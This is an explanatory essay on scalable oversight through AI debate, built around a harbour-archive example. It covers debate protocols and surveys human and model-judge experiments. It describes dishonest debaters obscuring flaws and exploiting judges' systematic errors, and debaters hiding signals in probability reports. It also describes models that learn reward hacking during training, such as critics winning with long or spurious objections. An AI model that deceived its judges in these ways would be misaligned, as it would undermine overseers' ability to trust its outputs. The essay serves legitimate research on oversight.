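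"AI Safety via Debate" presents its PSPACE result as an analogy, not as a prediction that real models will solve every problem in that class. The result shows that, in principle, the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, limits what debate can answer. But however able the debaters are, they may be unable to work out from the surviving documents what the harbour master knew, even if they can count the storm warnings in a register.

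### One branch of the harbour argument

The complete case for an answer forms a tree. The main claim depends on several smaller claims, each of which depends on others. Suppose the port archive also holds the telegraph messenger's receipt book. Part of the tree for "yes" might look like this:

- The warning reached the harbour master before the ship sailed.
  - The ship sailed at 14:30.
  - The telegram reached the harbour office at 14:10.
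  - The harbour master had the telegram in his hands before 14:30.
    - He was in his office that afternoon.
    - The messenger gave the telegram to him and not to a clerk.
      - The signature in the receipt book is his.
      - The time beside the signature is 14:20.

The opponent accepts the two times but disputes the claim that the harbour master had the telegram. The first debater replies that the harbour master was in his office and that the messenger gave it to him there. When the opponent disputes the handover, the first debater cites the receipt book, and the opponent answers that the signature is a clerk's. The judge then checks the name on that page and rejects the argument for "yes" if it is a clerk's, or the objection if it is the harbour master's.

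The judge has read one document and knows little about the rest of the tree. If each claim rested on three smaller claims, for four levels, the tree would have 81 endpoints, and the debate would reach only one. One branch can still be enough to judge the main claim, because every claim in this tree has to be true for the main claim to be true. The opponent needs only one false claim and has an incentive to attack the one most likely to be false. If the main claim survives that attack, it would probably have survived the others.

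Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between professionals. An amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. However, if one player is weak, the result is little evidence that the other played well. In the harbour debate, an opponent that wasted its turns disputing the sailing time would lose even if a clerk had signed for the telegram.

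Making debaters commit to an answer in advance also helps, because a liar that hasn't committed can adapt its story to whatever the judge has already seen. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues had an honest debater and a liar reveal six pixels in total to a program acting as judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't have to.

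### How little the judge has to read

The counting debate takes 16 divisions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter method called cross-examination. One debater writes out a whole calculation, and the other names one step where it goes wrong. For the register, the first debater would write a running total beside every entry. The opponent would name a line, and the judge would read that entry, the total beside it and the total above it.

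They measure the judge's work in queries, each of which reads one bit, a 0 or a 1. If the calculation has *m* elementary steps, each of which turns two bits into one, the judge needs at most:

*queries = log₂(m) + 3*

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to read which step the opponent named. The other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. A calculation with a million steps therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 queries.

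Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put this at about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is closer to a minimum, because a problem that depends on all million bits needs at least 20. If verifying the debate took a million cubed steps, their formula would give a limit of 63.

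Only the judge does less work. The first debater still has to write out every step, and the opponent has to check them all. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient. A historical document is also harder to read than a bit. An expert may need some time to decide whether a faded word in the register is "warning".

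### Whether historical arguments form such a tree

The harbour debate worked because the claim could be divided into parts, the judge could check the last part, the opponent could find a weak point, and the judge read the document correctly. A debate over a historical question can fail if any of these conditions is missing.

Debate resembles factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as dividing a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. The harbour claim is easy to divide because one false part is enough to defeat it. But many historical conclusions rest on cumulative evidence. Suppose the receipt book is lost, but ten independent clues, such as a tug captain's recollection that the harbour master was watching the sky, each favour "yes" by 1.5 to 1. Together they favour "yes" by about 58 to 1. If the opponent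 completely discredits one clue, the other nine still favour "yes" by about 38 to 1. A judge who rejected the answer because of that one flaw would be rejecting a well-supported answer.

Irving and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it. They also suggested having one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition. Likelihood ratios for independent sources meet that condition because they multiply, so their logarithms add.

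It works less well when sources depend on one another, as the newspapers depend on the harbour master's memoir. An opponent that examined the articles one at a time might find no mistake in any of them. The debaters need a separate claim in the tree that the four sources are independent, which the opponent can attack by showing that the newspapers copied the memoir.

The last document may also be missing. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it. If the receipt book has burned, the harbour argument ends at a claim that neither side can prove. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can defend the admission. In the harbour debate, a debater could argue that no surviving record shows who took the telegram, and its opponent could win by producing one. A debate that permits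 only "yes" or "no" rules this out. The judge must also be demanding, because debate is useless if a debater can always win by arguing that nobody can know anything for certain.

Even a document that survives may not end the argument. The judge in a mathematical debate can settle a point by checking whether a number is prime, but a signature in a receipt book still needs source criticism, since a clerk might have signed in the harbour master's name. The debaters can go on to argue about handwriting and office habits, but each of these questions needs evidence too, and eventually the archive has no more.

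### Flaws that neither debater can find

An opponent may know that a claim is false but be unable to show where the argument for it fails. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater divides a false claim into so many plausible parts that neither side can find the false one.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and asserts that none contains a factor, when exactly one does. The opponent knows that the claim is false but can only guess the range, with a one-in-100 chance of being right. The dishonest debater doesn't know which range it is either, so its behaviour can't help the opponent find it.

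Something similar could happen in the harbour debate. The ship's log gives 14:30 as the sailing time, but a debater might calculate 13:50 in 100 steps from tide tables, coal consumption and sightings from the shore. The opponent trusts the log but can't find the mistake in the calculation. The false calculation wins if the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw. But if the judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a reply, the opponent can defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

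The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits their computing time and shows that the debater arguing for the correct answer still has the higher expected payoff. But its debaters argue about the result of a fixed procedure, so the opponent can follow the procedure and object at the first step where the other debater departs from it. Historians have no such procedure for deciding what a harbour master knew.

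*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

For the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor. If it treats the ranges as independent, the chance that none of them contains a factor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it can show that the argument doesn't establish that the number is prime without finding the flaw. To win, the prover would have to find a range for which 99% is badly wrong, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the factor is.

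The same reply can defeat a true argument. Suppose a claim depends on 100 steps that are all correct, and the estimator gives each one a probability of 99%. Each estimate is only one point too low, so the prover cannot expose a large error in any of them. Together, though, they reduce the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which is that the true answer has an argument whose conclusion hardly changes in probability when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. If such an argument exists, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

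A short historical argument can meet this condition. If each of three steps has a probability of 99%, the conclusion still has a probability of 97%. Cumulative evidence can meet it too. If the five independent sources that gave odds of 243 to 1 were each 74% reliable instead of 75%, the odds would still be 187 to 1. The condition is hardest to meet for long chains of inference, such as the calculation from tides and coal.

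In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented another protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to know which part is false. It only has to understand the argument well enough to sample parts on which the conclusion depends heavily. How well this works depends on the argument's fractional block sensitivity, roughly the number of separate ways that errors could overturn the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps has a sensitivity of 100, because any one broken step overturns the conclusion. If the conclusion follows the majority of 100 witnesses and all of them agree, the sensitivity is below two, because about half would have to be wrong at once. The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do better if debaters can learn about the judge only by asking questions.

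### Judges who make systematic mistakes

All of these protocols end with a judge's decision. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal theories of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The paper models a person who checks one AI system's claim and sometimes makes mistakes. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a judge gets each check right 95% of the time, a true argument passes ten checks in a row about 60% of the time.

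A judge's occasional slips are less dangerous than mistakes a debater can predict. In the harbour case, most judges would assume that the register and the log used the same clock. If the telegraph office kept railway time and the ship kept local time, 14:10 in one might be later than 14:30 in the other. A debater who knew that judges overlook this could build its whole case on comparing the two recorded times.

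The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, although nobody knows which. But debaters choose the questions. Suppose judges get 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask about documents wrong, including comparisons of clock times. If a debater can steer every debate to clock times, the judge may be wrong in every debate.

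The post proposes letting the opponent overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would still hold if that many answers were wrong. In the harbour case, that debater would need evidence besides the two clock times, such as a witness who saw the harbour master reading the telegram as the ship cast off.

Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that nobody can measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows, and that a small share of all possible questions may include every question that matters to a particular case. The harbour debate depends on a handful of documents, a minute fraction of what archives hold, so an opponent with a 1% allowance could overrule the judge on all of them. The reply on the post was that researchers could estimate ε by having larger, more expert teams spend longer on the same questions. They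 could also raise the allowance until debates stopped being useful, then lower it a little. The first suggestion would work for documents that experts can date or decipher, but it doesn't answer the second objection.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They argued that there must be some level of judging ability above which debate works, and that nobody knew whether people had reached it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes to Irving and Askell the similar idea that debate helps only judges who meet a minimum standard. The danger appears to be real, since judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 responses.

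Training may make this worse, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in its experiments, but they also left critics less room to explain subtle errors, which would be a serious drawback in a dispute over clocks or handwriting.

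Several judges may do better than one. As Carro and colleagues describe it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy. This depends on the jurors making different mistakes. Even then, as with votes among AI agents, a larger jury does worse if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right about the clocks. Adding a telegraph historian and a retired ship's officer would help more than adding ten people who share the usual assumption, provided the other jurors listen to them or their votes count for more.

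Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury must be reliable even on the worst questions a debater could lead it to, not only on average. A good average score in an experiment with assigned statements therefore doesn't show that a jury will be reliable against a debater that searches for questions the jury gets wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests of juries. Weighting votes by confidence worked best for people in those tests, while enlarging a panel of similar models did not correct the majority's error.

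### Correct verdicts and framed evidence

A judge can reach the right verdict and still leave with a belief that a debater planted. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater usually has several ways to win honestly. It can choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. If it also has a hidden aim, it can pick the winning argument that best serves that aim.

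Suppose the harbour question is only whether the warning arrived in time. The debater arguing "yes" can win with the register and the receipt book. It can also mention, accurately, that the harbour master had ignored a warning the previous winter and had dined with the shipowner that week. The judge correctly decides that the warning arrived in time, but also gets the impression that the harbour master was corrupt, which nobody debated. The opponent gains nothing by correcting that impression, because it wouldn't change who wins.

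Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version based on the 2023 protocol. At each step, one debater reports a probability, the other may challenge it, and the judge rejects it only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. When the final result changes no faster than the probabilities at each step, the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The debater can shift every report within that limit, up to signal one answer to a hidden question and down to signal another, and still win about as often as before.

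Doubling the size of the shift roughly quadruples the information the transcript carries about the hidden question, until there is nothing more to reveal. The information can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so shifts that are each too small to challenge can add up to a clear signal. To limit this, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for persistent bias across several rounds. This rules out some hidden signals but gives the judge more work.

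Their proof measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden question. It does not show that a judge would notice the signal or believe it, and the verdict on the main question stays correct throughout. Evidence that framing changes what people think comes from other work. In an experiment by Shu and colleagues, for example, accurate summaries of a strike and a student protest slightly shifted readers' political opinions. In the harbour master's case, the remedy is a separate debate about the harbour master's character, in which an opponent would have a reason to explain the dinner.

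## Experiments on whether debate leads judges to the true answer

The theory of debate assumes skilled debaters and a judge whose mistakes stay within known limits. Experiments put real models and people in those roles, using questions with known answers. Researchers usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, don't tell the judge which is which, and report the judge's accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that pick the true answer.

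Judges' accuracy after a debate doesn't by itself show whether the debate helped, since a judge who gets 70% right might have done as well without it. Some researchers therefore have judges answer without a debate as a comparison. Others ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also shows how many judges switched to the right answer and how many switched away from it.

Most experiments also compare debate with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can question the consultant. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant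 would score 50%. To do better, the judge has to tell a good argument from a bad one without hearing the other side.

### Judges who could not read the text

Much of the work from 2022 to 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each passage contains the answers to its questions, so researchers have a ground truth. They can also give the debaters more information than the judge by letting only the debaters read the whole passage.

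Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022 on whether debate helps judges find the true answer, with people as both debaters and judges. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had better results with human debaters and with judges who had not read the passage. The judges could ask questions until they were satisfied, though this slightly lowered their score. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. More careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence and there was no opponent to point it out. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did not help.

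A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate between models did help. GPT-4 Turbo drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the most persuasive draft. Both human and model judges, who could not see the passage, answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy or no help. Human judges were more accurate than model judges under every arrangement, reaching up to 88%.

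These debates used verified quotations. A debater marks some words as a quotation, a program checks whether exactly those words appear in the passage, and the judge sees which quotations passed. A judge who can't read the passage can then rely on those quotations not being invented. But the program checks only the wording, so a debater can still cut a sentence short or quote only the line that supports its side.

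*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On these tasks the judge could see the whole problem, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller. Carro and colleagues add that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering directly, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

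Whether the judge can see the passage explains much of the disagreement between these studies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see it, and cites the Parrish studies as part of the evidence. Some of the benefit therefore comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking arguments better. If the port put the telegraph register online, for example, readers could look up the entry for 14:10 themselves, and the harbour debate would help them less. The debaters' skill matters too, since GPT-4's debates failed to help even though the passage was hidden. The Parrish debates were also very short.

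### COVID-19 claims with sources to cite

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer to a sourced debate. They recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." All 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

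Each judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. The judge then questioned two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. After removing incomplete and rushed work, the researchers had 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
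|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance. If the two worked equally well for them, a gap this large would still appear about one time in five. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. A test of whether the two groups responded differently was also inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it isn't clear that debate's advantage is larger for people with mainstream views.

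Consultants misled judges mostly by talking them out of correct answers. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one. Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well.

These figures also show how much depends on giving the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Across all the sessions, judges finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right in a share *r* of cases, their accuracy would be:

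*accuracy = 0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)*

When *r* is 0.5, this gives the 60% that Rahman and colleagues measured. It reaches debate's 70% when *r* is 0.7, and 79% when *r* is 0.9. People asking a chatbot that is right nine times in ten might therefore do better with its single answer than with a debate. But when that single answer is wrong, they would be right only 37% of the time. Debate is most useful when the chatbot is often wrong on the subject, or when somebody else has chosen which side it argues.

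Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which for *N* verdicts is:

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²*

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge who was 50% confident in every verdict would score 0.25, which is better than the average after consultancy.

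The ten-point lead is less certain because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable evidence because it compares the same people before and after, though careful people may also get more out of a debate.

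The abstract of the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate's lead over consultancy was 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. Since the lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4.

### What the citations did in that experiment

Debaters and consultants could cite web pages. For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected pages that supported the true version and misinformation that supported the false one, so both sides had something to cite. Misinformation was harder to find, and the researchers often had to search unreliable sites for it. GPT-4o then expanded the short extracts from the search results into longer passages. Debaters and consultants were citing this expanded version of each page, although the researchers took care that it reflected the original.

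The judges couldn't open the sources, so they had to decide from arguments with web addresses attached. The consultant's instructions made winning "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Some of the AI judges' instructions defined evidence as verified if it came with a highlighted point and a web address. That is a much weaker test than matching a quotation against the text, and a page of misinformation would pass it.

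The result is still encouraging for sourced debate, because people moved towards the truth even though the false side had citations too. But it can't show that the citations helped, because nobody could check them and no group read the same debates without them. When the researchers classified the advisers' methods of persuasion, they found that debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence, in about 67% of cases. Judges may have been responding to the content of that evidence, or only to the fact that someone disputed the other side's evidence.

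### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the claims. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In some sessions the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |
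| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

The personas raised accuracy but didn't make the model judge more like the people it imitated. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the matching person on 66.1% of verdicts with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on about 61% of verdicts, because both are usually right. A panel of such personas would therefore be a poor substitute for asking the public, even if it got more answers right.

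It isn't clear why the personas helped. Carro and colleagues used a similar method to give models true or false beliefs, but found those models only about as accurate as people. They suggest the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

### People and models as judges of the same claims

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so practice could not affect the comparison. The claims concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The five human experiments produced 507 judgments, but only some came from people who judged a debate alone.

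In that group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The rise is statistically significant, but 53 correct answers out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. The group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be due to a starting score that was low by chance.

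A separate group read the debates and answered before discussing them together. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although this gain was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion added nothing, with accuracy at 62.2% afterwards. Since the group started near 50%, a low starting score due to chance can't explain their improvement. The results from the two groups suggest that debate helps people with unfamiliar facts, perhaps by about ten percentage points.

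Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction on one point would carry over to a related one. For example, a judge might read the debate about United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and later be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find this question easier.

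Accuracy on such questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the difference was not significant. The researchers see this as a sign of transfer because final accuracy was almost the same as when the judges answered the question under debate. However, the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the transfer effect could be as large as the direct one or could be zero.

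Judges were right more often when they felt confident after a debate. Among people who judged alone or before a discussion, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of answers given with at least 75% confidence. A reader could reasonably give more weight to confident verdicts.

For AI judges, the results were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not given them any belief to start from.

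| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to attribute to chance. Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little, and a persuasive false argument could mislead them. Gemma, a very small model, was apparently too weak to evaluate the arguments and performed about as well as guessing.

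Judges given a false belief had more room to improve, but debate seldom corrected them. Among these judges, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions may be partly responsible, because each judge was told to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

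*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked for a condition that predicts when an AI judge will benefit from debate. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and nothing was hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. Another, the critic, read the solution and chose whether to agree with it. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct.

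The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This avoids the problem with ordinary consultancy, where the proposer can be told to defend an answer it would not have given. The score was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly even if most solutions were correct.

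| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be zero. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this. Those judges also did much less checking once a critic joined the debate, and summarised its disagreement as testimony.

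This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, which might by itself explain the result.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, their acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic achieved this by giving the judge something definite to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

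Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The team's summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that a solution and one opening critique worked as well as a full debate. This is probably because an input either breaks the program or doesn't. Once the judge has worked through it, the proposer's reply can't change the result, and further speeches repeat points the judge could already check.

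An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, two of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt how much the arguments help. The judge benefited from seeing a proposed answer, but not from reading arguments for it. When Elasky and Nakasako removed every speech and showed the judge only the proposed answers, its accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. On one set of coding problems, judges who saw no speeches did significantly better than those who read a debate.

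### Training models to win debates

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following a prompt. The original proposal was to train the debaters, in the hope that competition would favour honest arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this by training a model to debate against itself on questions about QuALITY passages. As the model learned to win, the judge became more accurate, even though the training never used the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

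Much of that advantage came from hearing a case for each answer. Double consultancy, in which the judge hears two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other, closed most of the gap with debate. This fits the finding that a single critique is nearly as good as a full exchange, since in both experiments the judge gained far more from hearing an opposing case than from the replies.

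Unlike prompting alone, training can also teach a model to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers when its reward depends on another model's verdict. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied it with competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fixed as the judge.

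In the ordinary method, the model writes a solution and the judge approves or rejects it. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic who attacks the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so one's reward rises only when the other's falls.

Under the ordinary method, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the correct answers for much longer. At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.7% of new problems, and the model trained without it solved 72.6%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

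*(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45*

The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and would probably train it for too long.

The critic could also exploit the judge. The judge favoured long texts, so the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem until the researchers imposed a word limit. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

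Replies were more useful here than they had been without training, because a debater that has learned to invent objections gives its opponent something worth answering. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the model hacked it faster, but an extra round in which the writer answered the critic offset this.

### How far the results apply to history

None of these experiments used disputes among historians, and the usual design largely excludes them. Rahman and colleagues filtered out claims that were vague, out of date or impossible to verify, because they could not have scored a judge's answers about them. Their 70% result therefore applies to questions that experts had already settled. The topic closest to history is supersonic aircraft, where the facts are not in doubt but few people know them.

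The studies with hidden text are probably the best guide to a debate about an archive, because in both cases the debaters have read documents that the judge has not, and one debater can quote a line that the other left out. But in the QuALITY studies, both debaters have the complete passage, and it contains the answer. In the harbour case, a fire may have destroyed the page that mattered, or only one debater's search may have found it.

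That difference also affects the finding about rebuttals. A reply to a critique of a computer program usually contains no new evidence, since everyone already has the program, but a reply in a debate about history may cite another document. For example, if the critic objects that a clerk could have signed for the telegram, the first debater might answer with the receipt book, which a judge who stopped after the critique would never see.

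AI judges are likely to gain least from debates about famous events, which their training covers well. In Carro's experiment, they already knew so much at the start that debate could do little for them. A debate about an obscure port is more promising because the judge would start near 50% accuracy, but it is also riskier because the judge would know too little to notice a plausible falsehood. The work on critics suggests giving such a judge the documents themselves and making sure it checks them.

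Another limitation is that judges must choose between two answers, so accuracy gives no credit to a judge who concludes that the surviving records don't settle the question. The Brier score gives some credit, because it penalises a judge who is 90% confident in a wrong answer far more than one who is 55% confident.

Researchers could get a ground truth for history from disputes that a later discovery settled. They would give the debaters only the documents known before the discovery, and score the judge against the answer the discovery revealed. In the harbour case, they would hold back the receipt book and see whether the judge could reach the right answer from the register, the log and the memoir. Models that had read about the discovery in training would spoil the test, so the cases would have to come from archives that nobody has put online.

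## How the public judges cited answers from rival chatbots

In the experiments on debate, researchers recruited the judges, hid which debater had the true answer and scored every verdict. If Grok and Claude instead argued about the harbour master on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, the voters would be people who happened to see the debate and cared enough to respond. They would know which company made each system, and many would already have an opinion of that company. They could open the sources, but probably few would. Some would see only a screenshot that one side had picked, as with Musk's post about "stolen land".

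The closest evidence comes from people who asked chatbots to check posts on X, voted on pairs of cited answers, or discussed politics with a model trying to persuade them.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

Anyone on X can tag Grok or Perplexity's chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true, and the chatbot replies in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and most of it concerned politics, economics and current events.

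When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases they disagreed strongly, with one rating the claim true and the other false. The remaining third were presumably milder differences, such as "true" against "partly true".

A later comparison found much more agreement. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. It agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. But these figures leave out every post on which either system gave no clear answer. Leaving the milder differences out of the earlier figures gives a similar result:

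*52.6 ÷ (52.6 + 13.6) = 79%*

Two chatbots can agree and both be wrong, so Renault and colleagues also compared them with human fact-checkers on 100 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers and one another | 64.0% |

Both chatbots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok's 45.5% disagreement rate isn't an error rate, because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another on more than a third of their ratings, so even a perfect chatbot would have disagreed with some of them.

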